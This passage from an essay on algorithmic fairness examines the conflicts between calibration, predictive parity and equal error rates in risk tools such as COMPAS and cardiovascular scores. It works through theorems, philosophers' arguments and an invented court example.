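If two groups have the same PPV and the same false negative rate but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ. Those rates are proportional to p/(1 − p), where p is the group's base rate. In Broward County, the base rates were 51% for black defendants and 39% for white defendants, so p/(1 − p) was 1.04 and 0.64 respectively. A tool with equal PPVs and equal false negative rates would therefore have had a false positive rate about 1.6 times as high for black defendants. Chouldechova concluded that the imbalance ProPublica had found resulted directly from using a tool with predictive parity on groups with different rates of reoffending.

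These theorems do not recommend a single threshold. In the invented court, it fails both equal error rates and Chouldechova's version of predictive parity.

Researchers disagree about what the theorems mean. Kleinberg and colleagues consider all three requirements natural ideas of fairness, and conclude that almost any set of risk scores is open to a reasonable complaint of bias. Corbett-Davies and Goel reply that the theorems mostly reveal conflicts between criteria that were already poor measures of fairness. The dispute is over which of the conflicting criteria matter, and the algebra can't settle that.

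### When the gaps vanish, and when they only move

Researchers have since studied how large the gaps must be and which way they must go. In *Algorithmic fairness with monotone likelihood ratios*, Camp (2025) showed that the direction is predictable if the groups' risk distributions differ in a regular way. The relevant ratio is the share of group B at a given level of risk divided by the share of group A at that level. In the invented groups, it is 0.5 at a risk of 10%, 1.33 at 30% and 3 at 60%. If this ratio never falls as risk rises, and the outcome becomes more common as scores rise in the same way in both groups, the group with the higher base rate has more detentions, more false positives and fewer false negatives at every threshold that has people on both sides.

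Camp also found minimum sizes for the gaps. The ratio of the false negative rates is at least as large as the ratio of the base rates, or the ratio of the false positive rates is at least as large as the ratio of the shares without the outcome, or both. Both are true in the invented court. A's false negative rate is 3.1 times B's, while B's base rate is 1.6 times A's. B's false positive rate is 1.9 times A's, while the share without the outcome is 1.2 times as large in A as in B. COMPAS scores in Broward County also meet the condition, so a gap in the direction ProPublica reported was to be expected at any threshold. Groups A and C don't meet it, so C can have more detentions than A at one threshold and fewer at another.

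Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, turned the impossibility theorem of Kleinberg and colleagues into an equation. It applies to any score that is calibrated for the population as a whole, even if not within each group:

miscalibration + imbalance = mean squared error × (B's share of those with the outcome − B's share of those without it)

Miscalibration here is the difference between the groups' outcome rates at the same score, and imbalance is the difference between their average scores given the same outcome. Both are averages, weighted most heavily where there are many people and the groups are well mixed. Mean squared error is the average squared difference between a person's score and the outcome, coded 0 or 1. Elzayn and Goldin call the right-hand side the "total unfairness budget".

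In the invented court, the mean squared error is 0.162. Group B includes 33 of the 54 people who would offend (61.1%) and 67 of the 146 who would not (45.9%), a difference of 0.152. The budget for miscalibration and imbalance together is 0.162 × 0.152, or about 0.025. Since the scores are calibrated within each group, miscalibration is zero and imbalance accounts for all of it. About 0.017 comes from people who would not offend and 0.008 from people who would.

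Therefore, changing the scores without changing their accuracy can only shift unfairness from one kind to another, while better prediction reduces the total. Elzayn and Goldin checked this on the COMPAS data. Models with more features were more accurate and had less total unfairness. Standard methods for making scores fairer tended to reduce one kind of unfairness, increase another and raise the total, because they made the predictions less accurate.

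The budget is a net figure, so opposite gaps can cancel. Groups A and C have equal base rates, so their budget is zero. But the average predicted risk for harmless people is 18% in A and 21% in C, while for those who would offend it is 33% in A and 21% in C. Weighted by the number of people in each category, the two differences cancel exactly. Better prediction also cannot remove some gaps. If the court could predict perfectly, it would never jail a harmless person, but it would still jail 21 people from A and 33 from B.

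The conflict is less strict when the outcome is a quantity instead of a yes or no. Elzayn and Goldin give a counterexample, which can be restated in terms of loans. Suppose the share of a loan that borrowers fail to repay is spread evenly from 0% to 100%, and a bank can tell only whether each borrower will fail to repay more or less than half. It predicts a loss of 75% for the worse borrowers and 25% for the better ones. One group makes up 90% of the worse borrowers and 10% of the better ones, but within each of these categories, both groups have the same distribution of losses. The predictions are calibrated within each group, and people with the same loss always have the same score, even though the predictions are imperfect and the groups' average losses differ.

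In *The Pokémon Theorem*, Smola and Smola (2026) extend the conflict to statistical parity for yes-or-no outcomes. When base rates differ, no informative but imperfect score can satisfy any two of these three conditions: the same distribution of scores in each group, the same distribution in each group among people with the same outcome, and sufficiency. They also prove that no finite list of fairness criteria can certify a decision as fair. If the groups' features are distributed differently, some further comparison will reveal a difference, even when base rates are equal. The proof is mathematically sound, but this conclusion depends on counting any statistical difference between the groups as a possible unfairness. Someone who worries about infra-marginality would reply that we should expect such differences between different groups of people.

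Some gaps between groups with equal base rates are not harmless in this sense. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall*, a 2026 paper on predicting rare violence, models two groups with equal rates of violence, one of which is policed more heavily. It assumes that non-violent people in that group have more of the recorded markers that a risk tool counts than non-violent people in the other group. In one worked case, the false positive rate is 14.8% in the heavily policed group and 1.1% in the other, and a person the tool flags is about six times as likely to be violent in the less policed group. The tool uses one cut-off for the number of markers, but the same number indicates a lower risk in the heavily policed group. Unlike the gap between A and B, this one arises because the tool applies different thresholds to true risk.

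## Can unequal error rates be unfair when the threshold is the same?

The invented court jails a larger share of the harmless people in group B than in group A, although it applies one threshold to everyone. ProPublica took a gap of this kind as proof of bias, while Corbett-Davies and Goel think it is weak evidence about fairness. A few years later, philosophers asked whether an obviously fair procedure could have unequal error rates, and whether people in the group with the higher error rate have a complaint against anyone.

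### Coins in two rooms

Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, imagines people who each receive a coin at random. The coins have different biases, and each carries a label with its exact chance of landing heads. The people then go at random into one of two rooms. A predictor uses the number on each person's label as their risk score and predicts heads if it is above 50%.

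In room A, 12 people have coins with a 75% chance of heads and 8 have coins with a 12.5% chance. In room B, 10 people have coins with a 60% chance and 10 have coins with a 40% chance. If the coins land heads at exactly these rates, 10 of the 20 people in each room get heads. The base rates are therefore equal, but the chances are distributed differently.

| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Average score of people who get heads | 69% | 52% |
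| Average score of people who get tails | 31% | 48% |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 40% |
| Heads, of those predicted heads | 75% | 60% |
| Tails, of those predicted tails | 87.5% | 60% |
| False positive rate divided by false negative rate | 3 | 1 |
| All errors, as a share of everyone | 20% | 40% |
| Predicted heads, as a share of everyone | 60% | 50% |
| Predicted heads divided by actual heads | 1.2 | 1 |

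Each row corresponds to a fairness criterion from the literature, and the predictor fails all ten. It does satisfy calibration within groups, because a score of 75% means a 75% chance of heads in either room. Hedden argues as follows:

1. The predictor is perfectly fair to the people in both rooms.
2. It fails the ten criteria.
3. A perfectly fair predictor cannot fail a criterion that is necessary for fairness.
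4. Therefore none of the ten criteria is necessary for fairness.

Infra-marginality causes the gaps in error rates. Most coins in room A have a chance of heads far from 50%, which makes them easy to call, while those in room B are close to 50%.

One could object that a guess about a coin can't treat anyone unfairly. Hedden replies that even if we attached prizes and penalties to the predictions, nobody would do worse because of the room they were in. A more serious objection is that rooms are nothing like races, since nobody has oppressed the people of room B and being there has no effect on their coins. Hedden accepts this, but points out that one counterexample is enough to show that a criterion isn't necessary. That defence works, but it leaves open whether equal error rates are necessary for fairness between groups with a history of injustice. He also allows that unequal rates may be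 evidence of unfairness.

The coin case counters one objection to a common threshold, that it leads to unequal error rates, but it doesn't give a reason to adopt one. The predictor may seem fair because its scores are accurate or because it uses the same cut-off for everyone. Suppose it read every label correctly but predicted heads above 50% in room A and above 30% in room B. Its scores would be just as accurate and still calibrated, but it would now predict heads for everyone in room B. Hedden thinks different cut-offs might be unfair, but he also lists them among the ways a society could respond to the harmful effects of a fair predictor.

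### Who has a complaint?

Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, argues that any decision based on a prediction exposes people to the risk of a mistake, and that a fair procedure weighs their interests properly when it sets the threshold. If mistakes are equally bad for members of both groups, the threshold should be the same. To equalize false positive rates, the invented court would have to jail some people in A with a 10% risk and release some in B with a 30% risk. It would have to do so because of how risk is distributed in the two groups, even if jail is equally bad for both.

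Long tests the idea on a course with two discussion sections of 30 students. In section 1, 20 papers deserve an A and 10 deserve a B. In section 2, 10 deserve an A and 20 deserve a B. The lecturer gives 10 Bs in section 1 and 20 in section 2, and in each section one in five of those Bs is a mistake. So she marked down 2 of the 20 A-quality papers in section 1 (10%) and 4 of the 10 in section 2 (40%). Filbert, one of the four, complains that he was four times as likely to get the wrong grade as an equally good student in section 1.

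Long agrees that Filbert's grade is wrong, but not that the lecturer was unfair to his section:

1. A higher false positive rate in someone's group gives him no reason to wish he belonged to the other group.
2. If he has no such reason, he can't complain that the difference in rates is unfair to him.
3. If nobody in the group can make that complaint, the difference is not enough to make the procedure unfair to the group.

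Filbert has no reason to prefer section 1 because the lecturer would have graded him in the same way there. Suppose she had been slightly harsher in section 1, giving 12 Bs of which 3 were mistakes. The false positive rate there would be 15%, still far below 40%, but Filbert would be better off in section 2.

The grades in this example are less even-handed than they look. A B is equally reliable in both sections, but an A is correct for 18 of 20 students in section 1 and only 6 of 10 in section 2. Filbert might reasonably wonder whether the lecturer reads both sets of papers in the same way. The invented court avoids this problem because its scores are calibrated at every level of risk. If a harmless man from group B with a 30% risk were in group A and had the same features, the court would still jail him.

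"With the same features" is a large assumption when the groups are races. Filbert's section didn't affect the quality of his paper, but a defendant's race can affect where he lives and how often the police stop him. If he had grown up in the other group, he might have had a cleaner record and gone free, so he may have a reason to wish he had grown up in it. Long's defender can answer that this is a complaint about how the defendant got his record, or about the court's use of it. Equalizing false positive rates would not address that complaint directly, because it would help or harm defendants by group, whether or not an injustice had affected their records.

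Many people still feel that harmless defendants should face the same risk of jail whatever their group. Long thinks this intuition comes from cases without uncertainty. Suppose 50 men and 100 women are known to be short enough for a caving trip that has 120 places. A fair lottery would give each of them the same one-in-five chance of missing out. A court cannot hold a lottery among harmless defendants, because it doesn't know who they are.

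In 2023, the philosopher Sune Holm used John Broome's theory that fairness means satisfying people's claims in proportion to their strength to make sense of both sides. If being harmless gives a defendant a claim to release, all harmless defendants have equal claims, but the invented court satisfies 68% of these claims in A and 40% in B. If the claim depends instead on the evidence of risk, a single threshold treats equal claims equally. On this view, the rival criteria are based on the same idea of fairness but differ on what gives someone a claim. In *Broomean(ish) Algorithmic Fairness?*, Castro considers Holm's use of the theory fatally flawed but thinks the theory can still help.

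Holm's approach also suggests a weakness in the lottery reply. A person can have a claim that nobody can recognise, as an innocent man does when the evidence against him is strong. But his claim seems a better reason to look for more evidence, or to compensate him later, than to apply a different threshold to other people.

Long also argues that equalizing false positive rates sometimes leads to absurd recommendations. For example, a programme might give money to people at high risk of rearrest. Black defendants in Broward County had a higher base rate of rearrest, so equalizing false positive rates would mean setting a higher threshold for them. The programme would then refuse some black people while paying white people with the same risk.

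Equalizing false negative rates would again favour A. If the programme paid everyone in the invented groups with a risk of 25% or more, it would miss a larger share of the future offenders in A than in B. A supporter of equal error rates therefore can't avoid this result by arguing that the harmful mistake here is to miss someone who needs the money. The supporter could insist on equal rates only where they help a disadvantaged group, but then the reason for the adjustment would be the group's disadvantage rather than the unequal rates.

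### How a court weighs its mistakes

Hellman (2020), in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, starts with a juror who is 75% sure that John punched Bill. The juror should acquit John at a criminal trial but find him liable if Bill sues. The evidence is the same in both cases, but convicting an innocent person is a much worse mistake than making him pay damages. Hellman concludes that predictive parity mainly concerns what to believe, and that a measure of fair treatment should concern what to do.

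Hellman describes two ways to write a rule for action. The rule can specify how confident the decision-maker must be, or it can specify a ratio between the two kinds of mistake, as in the jurist William Blackstone's maxim that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If juries needed proof beyond reasonable doubt to convict white defendants but only a balance of probabilities to convict black defendants, everyone would recognise this as racial discrimination. Hellman argues that different error ratios can be discriminatory in the same way. She uses the term *error ratio parity* for the requirement that the ratio of false positive to false negative rates be the same in each group.

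But the two kinds of rule are not equivalent. In the invented court, the false positive rate is 1.1 times the false negative rate in group A and 6.6 times in group B, even though the court values a prevented crime at four times the harm of a detention in both. Hellman recognises that if the police arrested the first hundred people they met on the street, the ratio of mistakes should be very different from the ratio among strong suspects, even under the same standard of proof. Unequal ratios therefore don't show that a court values the groups' freedom differently, and she describes a lack of parity as "not constitutive of unfairness".

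She does think it is a reason to look for two kinds of unfairness. The data may be biased, as arrest records can be, or accurate data may lead to what she calls *compounding injustice*. Suppose black children go to worse schools and leave earlier, and leaving school early predicts reoffending. A court that uses education to estimate risk then treats people worse because others have already treated them badly. A parole board might also keep a prisoner locked up because he was abused as a child and such prisoners reoffend more often.

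The error ratio is not a very reliable warning sign. It is 3 in one of Hedden's rooms and 1 in the other, although nothing is wrong in either. It could also be equal in two groups when the arrest data are badly biased. Anyone who knows that the base rates differ already has a reason to check the data. Hellman answers that unequal ratios show how a difference in base rates affects people, and so give an additional reason to spend money on better data. That is a sensible use for the ratios, but it doesn't make them a test of fairness.

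Compounding injustice is a harder problem for a single threshold, because it can occur when every estimate of risk is correct. If childhood abuse has raised a prisoner's risk to 30%, the rule treats him like everyone else at 30%. A defender could reply that releasing him would shift the danger to people who did him no wrong. The legal scholar Aziz Huq adds that much violent crime takes place within racial groups, so a minority may gain from detentions that fall heavily on its members. He would judge the system by its total effect on the minority. Hellman rejects that test because she is asking whether the system treats black defendants fairly relative to white defendants, and a benefit to other black people does not show that it does.

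Even if she is right about this, her argument supports leniency towards people whose risk results from an injustice, not equal error rates in particular. A court could show that leniency while its error rates remained unequal, and equalising the rates might not help the abused prisoner.

### Are people like coins?

Viganò, Hertweck and colleagues (2022), in *People are not coins*, accept that Hedden's predictor is fair but deny that we can conclude much from this about tools like COMPAS. We can measure a coin's bias by tossing it many times, but we can't release a defendant over and over to see how often he offends, so the tool has to estimate his risk from the behaviour of people who resemble him.

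Viganò and colleagues think it matters morally whether a prediction about someone is based on that person's own behaviour or on other people's. For example, one car insurer might set a woman's premium using only her own driving history, while another uses the accidents of people of her age and sex. The second insurer makes her pay for other people's accidents. Several philosophers hold that we have a duty to treat people as individuals, though other considerations can outweigh it. If they are right, a prediction based on other people's behaviour needs a justification, such as the crimes it will prevent. Viganò and colleagues suggest that this justification may succeed only if the harm of mistakes is proportionate across groups, which equal error rates might ensure.

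The legal scholar Frederick Schauer doubts that the two kinds of evidence are so different, because even evidence about one person depends on generalisations. A woman's past accidents predict her future ones only if drivers tend not to change. Viganò and colleagues reply that we can still generalise from one person's past without using anyone else's outcomes.

Hedden's own paper gives a stronger reply in a second version of the case, which randomly assigns real people to two rooms. The case allows any calibrated algorithm that predicts some behaviour, such as reoffending, from their features. The error rates in the rooms may differ, but that does not make the algorithm unfair to the people in either room, even if it learned from thousands of other defendants. Because this version uses people instead of coins, an argument for equal error rates has to depend on how races differ from randomly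 assigned rooms.

Equal error rates would not make the predictions more individual either. The court would still judge each defendant by what similar people had done, and would also adjust his threshold because of his group. Viganò and colleagues are right that Hedden hasn't proved equal error rates unnecessary for every kind of prediction, but they claim only that equal error rates might matter.

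### Changing what counts as an error

Other philosophers have tried to keep equal error rates while avoiding infra-marginality. In 2023, David Gray Grant defended a new version of *equalized odds*, the requirement that groups have the same false positive rate and the same false negative rate. Under the usual version, a detention is a mistake if the defendant would not have offended, even if the chance that he would was 60%. Under Grant's version, the correctness of a decision depends on whether the person really had the quality that would justify it, which may be a high enough objective chance of offending.

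The predictor predicts heads for everyone whose coin favours heads and tails for everyone whose coin favours tails. By Grant's count it makes no mistakes, so it satisfies equalized odds and is no longer a counterexample.

Under Grant's version, a court that uses one threshold can still be unfair. Suppose that of the 40 people in B with an estimated risk of 30%, 20 have an individual risk of 10% and 20 have a risk of 50%, but the court cannot tell them apart. It then wrongly jails 20 of the 50 people in B whose individual risk is below the 25% threshold. If the estimates for A are right for each person, the court wrongly jails nobody there. Grant thinks errors like this are more common for marginalised people, because poverty and exclusion produce evidence against them even when they are not dangerous.

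This is one of the best arguments that a common threshold on the available evidence can be unfair to a group. But the court in the example has no way to discover the problem, and Grant accepts that we may be unable to tell whether a procedure is fair. The argument also works only if each defendant has an objective chance of offending that doesn't depend on which features the court observes, and it is disputed whether anyone has such a chance.

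Fabian Beigang, also in 2023, proposed comparing only members of the two groups who are alike in the relevant respects. If the relevant respect is true risk, we can match 30 people from each invented group at 10%, 30 at 30% and 10 at 60%. Among these 70 pairs, the court jails 25 of the 52 harmless people from each group. The matched groups also have equal false negative rates and equal proportions of detainees who would offend. The criteria no longer conflict because the matched groups have the same risk distribution.

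If we match people on the same risk that the court uses, matching will by design show that the court treats similar people alike. Someone who shares ProPublica's concern could object that matching leaves out 30 people in B, most of them at the highest risk, and that the harmless ones among them are in jail too. Matching on something else, such as previous convictions, could give a different result. The disagreement about which error rates to compare then becomes a disagreement about which people are alike. Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, counts Beigang and Holm among the philosophers who try to reconcile the criteria. Hu also questions all such measures for a different reason, which is that every person belongs to many groups and it is unclear which one should determine what his score means.

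### Is calibration itself necessary?

Hedden's coin example doesn't rule out calibration as a requirement of fairness, but it doesn't prove that fairness requires it either. He argues for the requirement separately, on the grounds that if the same score indicated different risks in two groups, the meaning of a person's score would depend on his group. He adds that fairness may require only the weaker condition of sufficiency.

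Benjamin Eva argued in 2022, as *Reevaluating COMPAS* recounts, that sufficiency is too weak and that fairness also requires *base rate tracking*, which means that the difference between two groups' average scores must match the difference between their base rates. Suppose the invented court relabels its 60% scores as 95% and leaves the others alone. Sufficiency still holds, because people with the new score offend equally often in both groups. But B has three times as many people with that score, so its average rises more. The averages are now 24.5% in A and 43.5% in B, a gap of 19 points, while the base rates differ by only 12, so the scores overstate how much higher the risk is in B.

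This identifies a fault in the scores. A judge who reads "95%" might give a harsher sentence, and more of the people harmed would be from B. But the relabelling changes nobody's treatment if the court detains everyone who scores 25% or more. Base rate tracking also allows some very bad scores. If the court shuffled the original scores at random within each group, the group averages would stay the same, but the court would jail people without regard to their risk.

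*An Impossibility Theorem for Base Rate Tracking and Equalised Odds* (Stewart, Eva and colleagues, 2024) proves that base rate tracking is strictly weaker than calibration but still incompatible with equal error rates (equalized odds), except in trivial cases. Suppose equalized odds holds, so that people who would not offend have an average score of x in both groups, and people who would offend have an average of y. Because the base rates differ by 12 points, the gap between the groups' average scores is 0.12 × (y − x). Base rate tracking requires that gap to be 0.12, which happens only if prediction is perfect, with y equal to 1 and x equal to 0. *New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms* (Nielsen and Stewart, 2024) proposes a different weakening of calibration, called spanning, that is compatible with equalized odds.

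Loi and Heitz (2022), in *Is calibration a fairness requirement?*, argue that the answer depends on how people use the scores. In their first case, a website predicts how likely Ann and Bob are to enjoy each film. Its scores are accurate for women but not for men. Watching a film is worth +1 to someone who likes it and −1 to someone who doesn't, so it makes sense to watch whenever the chance of enjoying it is above 50%. Ann does as well as she can by following her scores, but Bob, following his, sometimes watches films he will probably dislike or skips ones he would probably enjoy.

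Equal error rates would not protect Bob. The website could mislead men and women equally often but steer men towards films they have a 10% chance of liking and women towards films they have a 40% chance of liking. The average loss per bad recommendation would then be 0.8 for men and 0.2 for women. The example also counts against Hellman's claim that accuracy mainly concerns belief, because Bob is made worse off by acting on what the scores lead him to believe.

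In the second case, a judge has calibrated estimates of how likely prisoners are to reoffend, but uses different thresholds for men and women so that the error rates are equal. The judge's "high risk" and "low risk" labels are therefore not calibrated. Loi and Heitz count only the harm of refusing parole to someone who would not reoffend. Men and women who would not reoffend face the same expected harm, so the judge does not discriminate under Loi and Heitz's definition.

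That conclusion depends on averaging over harmless people only, and they acknowledge in a note that the harms may be unequal if everyone is included. For example, if the invented court equalizes false positive rates while keeping 110 people in jail, it detains about 46% of the harmless people in each group, which is 37 harmless detainees per hundred members of A and 31 per hundred members of B. The calculation also leaves out anyone a released prisoner attacks.

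In *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, Lippert-Rasmussen also doubts that calibration is necessary. He argues that in ordinary hiring we don't think a lack of calibration entails unfair bias, and that it is hard to see why algorithms should be different.

A defender of the single threshold can agree that uncalibrated yes-or-no labels need not be unfair. The invented court's labels are uncalibrated even though it uses one threshold, since its detainees from B are more likely to offend than those from A. The defender objects that Loi and Heitz's judge treats prisoners differently because of their sex, keeping one locked up and releasing another who is just as likely to reoffend.

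## Does a calibrated score guarantee one threshold on true risk?

True risk is always calibrated, but a score can be calibrated without matching each person's true risk. A court can therefore apply one cut-off to calibrated scores and still hold two groups to different thresholds on true risk.

True risk is calibrated within each group. Among members of a group who each have a true risk of 30%, 30% of the people with each combination of features have the outcome, so 30% do overall. This assumes that the features include or reveal the person's group. Otherwise, r(x) is an average across groups, and one group may have the outcome at a higher rate than its scores. It is reasonable to expect a good estimate of risk to be calibrated, as Corbett-Davies and colleagues point out, but many bad estimates are calibrated too.

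### Calibrated scores that hide information

Suppose the court in the running example stops distinguishing between members of A and gives all 100 a score of 21%, the group's base rate. Twenty-one of them would offend, so the scores are still calibrated. Nobody in A now reaches the 25% cut-off, so ten people in A with a true risk of 60% go free, while the court jails 40 people in B whose true risk is 30%.

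The court could instead give everyone in B the same score, 33%. They would all go to jail, including 30 people with a risk of 10%. The table uses the earlier scale, on which each prevented offence adds 4 and each detention subtracts 1.

| Scores the court uses | Detained from A | Detained from B | Offences prevented | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True risk for everyone | 40 | 70 | 45 | 70 |
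| 21% for all of A, true risk for B | 0 | 70 | 30 | 50 |
| True risk for A, 33% for all of B | 40 | 100 | 48 | 52 |
| 21% for all of A, 33% for all of B | 0 | 100 | 33 | 32 |

In the last row, the court jails everyone in B and nobody in A, yet its scores are calibrated within each group and its cut-off is the same for both.

Calibrated scores can be used to discriminate even when both groups have the same base rate. Corbett-Davies and colleagues imagine an official who wants to release every white defendant and applies a 30% threshold to everyone. In both races, 20% of defendants reoffend. He uses information such as previous arrests to sort black defendants into groups with risks of 10%, 20% and 40%, but gives every white defendant the average score of 20%. The scores are calibrated, but the only defendants he detains are the black defendants who score 40%.

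American banks once did something similar through *redlining*, refusing loans across whole neighbourhoods. Corbett-Davies and Goel describe a bank that scores applicants by zip code alone. Within each zip code, black and white applicants default equally often, but black applicants tend to live where defaults are more common. The bank can cite its calibrated scores to justify turning away nearly all black applicants, including many with good incomes and credit histories. This is discrimination in Becker's sense because the bank loses profitable customers. Unlike the official, who ignores information about people he wants to favour, the bank ignores information about people it wants to exclude. Whether pooling helps or harms a group depends on whether the group's average risk is below or above the cut-off.

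Corbett-Davies and colleagues describe a method that would look less suspicious than giving a whole group the same score. An official adds random noise to the true risk of each person in the favoured group, then fits an ordinary statistical model that predicts the outcome from the noisy figures. Because these figures contain less information than the true risks, the model's predictions cluster more tightly around the group's average. They remain calibrated because the model learned from real outcomes. In the researchers' illustration, nobody in the favoured group is left above the cut-off. An auditor who has only the scores and outcomes cannot tell whether the data were poor to begin with or someone added noise deliberately.

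That difference matters because the single-threshold rule only requires a court to use the information it has. If the court knew nothing about the members of A except their group, it could release them all without breaking the rule. So an auditor needs to know what data the court had, as well as how the scores performed.

Corbett-Davies and colleagues knew of no evidence that anyone had built a risk tool this way on purpose, but warned that carelessness can have the same effect. Their own model predicted violent rearrest in Broward County slightly better than COMPAS did, so the COMPAS scores did not capture all the predictive information in the available data.

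### How little calibration rules out

Sufficiency, the weaker condition, doesn't require scores to rise with risk. The score s(x) = 1 − r(x) gives 90% to people with a 10% risk and 40% to people with a 60% risk. In both invented groups, 10% of the people who score 90% would offend, so sufficiency holds. Calibration within groups rules this score out because it requires 90% of those people to offend.

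Reich and Vijaykumar (2021), in *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness*, worked out exactly which decisions a court could present as one cut-off, t, on a calibrated score. In each group, the outcome rate must be at least t among the people selected and below t among the rest. These conditions are necessary because everyone selected scores at least t, and calibration makes their average score equal their outcome rate. The same reasoning applies to those not selected. The conditions are also sufficient because the court can give everyone selected in a group the same score, equal to their outcome rate, whatever their individual risks, and do the same for the rest of the group.

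The invented court could use this method to disguise a rule that equalises false positive rates. As calculated earlier, that rule jails about 53 people from A and 57 from B. The court gives its detainees from A a score of 31% and everyone else in A a score of 10%. In B, the scores are 46% and 16%. All four scores are calibrated, and a threshold of 25% separates the detained from the released in both groups. But the court has jailed 13 people in A whose true risk is 10% and released 13 in B whose true risk is 30%.

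The impossibility theorems apply when a single output must both be calibrated and have equal error rates. Reich and Vijaykumar instead calibrate the score and equalise the error rates of the decision, and they report achieving both with the COMPAS data. They accept that equal error rates still generally make decisions less accurate than they could be. They present their result as good news, but it is a concern for anyone who wants one threshold on true risk, because a court can meet both conditions while treating equally risky people differently.

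### One cut-off on a miscalibrated score

If a score is miscalibrated, a decision-maker who in good faith applies one cut-off to everyone's score can end up applying different cut-offs to the true risks of different groups. Suppose doctors offer a drug to everyone whose score for heart disease is 7.5% or more. Of the women with a score of 7.5%, 5% develop the disease, compared with 10% of the men. If risk rises with the score in both sexes, the doctors are in effect offering the drug to women whose risk is at least 5% and men whose risk is at least 10%, so a woman with a 6% risk is offered it but a man with an 8% risk is not.

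Errors have this effect only when they move people across the cut-off, so relabelling the invented court's 60% scores as 95% changed nobody's treatment.

Doctors use risk scores to help decide which patients should get statins, which lower cholesterol. The American College of Cardiology and the American Heart Association advise doctors to consider statins for patients whose ten-year risk of a heart attack or stroke is above 7.5%, and to consider high-intensity treatment above 20%. Doctors usually estimate this risk with formulas called the Pooled Cohort Equations. Researchers have found that these formulas overestimate or underestimate risk for some groups defined by race, sex or illness.

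Pfohl, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Net benefit, calibration, threshold selection, and training objectives for algorithmic fairness*, used American insurance records from 2007 to 2019 to test whether fairness methods lead to better decisions about statins. The patients were aged 40 to 75, with no history of cardiovascular disease or statin use. The researchers trained models to predict heart attacks, strokes and fatal heart disease within ten years, correcting statistically for patients whose records ended early. They measured each model's *net benefit*, the reduction in disease from treating everyone above the threshold minus the harm of treating them.

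Pfohl and colleagues assumed that statins cut every patient's risk by 27.5%. At a risk of 7.5%, that is a reduction of about 2.1 percentage points. If 7.5% is the right threshold, the harm of treatment must be about as bad as 2.1 points of risk. For a patient whose true risk is 5%, the reduction is only 1.4 points, so treating her because her score is 7.5% does more harm than good.

The first experiment compared ordinary training, which minimises prediction error over the whole population, with methods that narrow gaps in accuracy between groups or improve accuracy for the worst-served group. No alternative consistently gave each group more net benefit. Some did better for certain groups, but only because their scores were better calibrated near the threshold. Once the researchers adjusted the cut-offs to correct for miscalibration, no alternative beat ordinary training for any group.

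In the second experiment, the researchers penalised models for unequal error rates. Without a penalty, Black patients had the highest true and false positive rates and Asian patients the lowest, which matched how common the disease was in each group. A strong penalty brought the rates close together, but it also pulled patients' scores towards the average, so the models overestimated risk for low-risk patients and underestimated it for high-risk patients. Net benefit fell for every racial and ethnic group, mostly because of this miscalibration. The models still ranked patients by risk nearly as well as before, so adjusting the cut-offs recovered much of the lost net benefit.

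These results support calibration near the threshold as a goal for medical scores if the records are equally accurate for every group, as the study assumes. The results also depend on a simple model of how statins work, and the researchers did not observe what happened when doctors used the scores.

Developers often get approximate calibration without aiming for it. If 100 men have a score of 20% and 30 of them develop the disease, raising their scores to 30% lowers the mean squared error from 0.22 to 0.21. Training that minimises error therefore tends to make this correction if the features identify them as men. Pfohl and colleagues expect ordinary training to calibrate scores in each group when the features reveal group membership. This is only a tendency, though. In their own results, the model without a penalty somewhat overestimated risk in every group, and adding a weak penalty for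 unequal error rates happened to improve calibration.

Two widely used sets of formulas can also disagree about the same patients. *Prediction of Cardiovascular Risk Among People with HIV Using the PREVENT Equations* compares the Pooled Cohort Equations with the newer PREVENT formulas. PREVENT gave a lower risk for 97% of the patients, and the average risk across all patients was 6.35 percentage points lower. Some patients moved out of the category for which doctors strongly recommend statins. Calibrated scores must average to the base rate, so the two sets of formulas cannot both be calibrated for these patients. The PREVENT scores were also much closer together, with the middle half of patients spanning 3.55 points, compared with 10.26 under the older formulas. Pooling also narrows the spread of scores, so even if PREVENT's average is right, it may separate these patients less well.

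### When scores become decisions

Some fairness criteria that hold for scores also hold for decisions made with a single cut-off. For example, if scores have the same distribution in two groups, any single cut-off selects the same share of each. Benger and Ligett (2026) point out in *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* that calibration does not carry over like this. Even if the scores are true probabilities, a single cut-off generally breaks predictive parity. In the invented court, detainees from B are more likely to offend than detainees from A. The offending rate among people the court releases is 10% in both groups, but only because everyone it releases has a risk of 10%.

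Canetti, Cohen and colleagues (2018), in *From Soft Classifiers to Hard Decisions*, had already shown that a common cut-off rarely achieves predictive parity. If both groups are scored from the same finite list, a court can always equalise the outcome rate among its detainees by detaining only people with the highest score. For some distributions of scores, no other common cut-off equalises it. If the invented court detained only people with a 60% risk, 60% of the detainees from each group would offend. But the rates among people it released would be 16.7% in A and 21.4% in B, so predictive parity would still fail.

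Canetti and colleagues argue that a decision-maker who wants predictive parity cannot ignore group membership, even with calibrated scores. Reducing a score to a yes or no discards different information about each group, so group membership becomes relevant again.

Using separate cut-offs to equalise repayment rates can lead a bank to reject a group's most reliable applicants. Baumann, Hannák and Heitz (2022), in *Enforcing Group Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, simulate a bank that gains 7 from a repaid loan and loses 3 from a default, so it should lend to anyone with at least a 30% chance of repaying. The average chance of repayment is 39% in one group and 60% in the other. With a 30% cut-off for everyone, 51% of borrowers in the first group repay and 63% in the second. The most profitable way to equalise those two rates is to require a 44% chance from the first group and only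 8% from the second. If the second group is a tenth the size of the first, the bank does best by rejecting anyone in the second group whose chance of repaying is *above* 84%, because this lowers the repayment rate among that group's borrowers.

Full predictive parity also requires equal outcome rates among the people not selected. Benger and Ligett show how to find the best rule that achieves this:

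1. For each group, find every pair of outcome rates, among those selected and those not selected, that some rule could produce. For any given number of people selected, a cut-off separates the two rates most, if necessary with a lottery among people exactly at the cut-off.
2. Keep only the pairs that are possible in both groups.
3. Search along the edge of this overlap for the pair with the smallest expected loss.
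4. If a group's own cut-off would separate the rates more than this pair does, weaken it by deciding some cases in that group by a lottery that ignores the scores.

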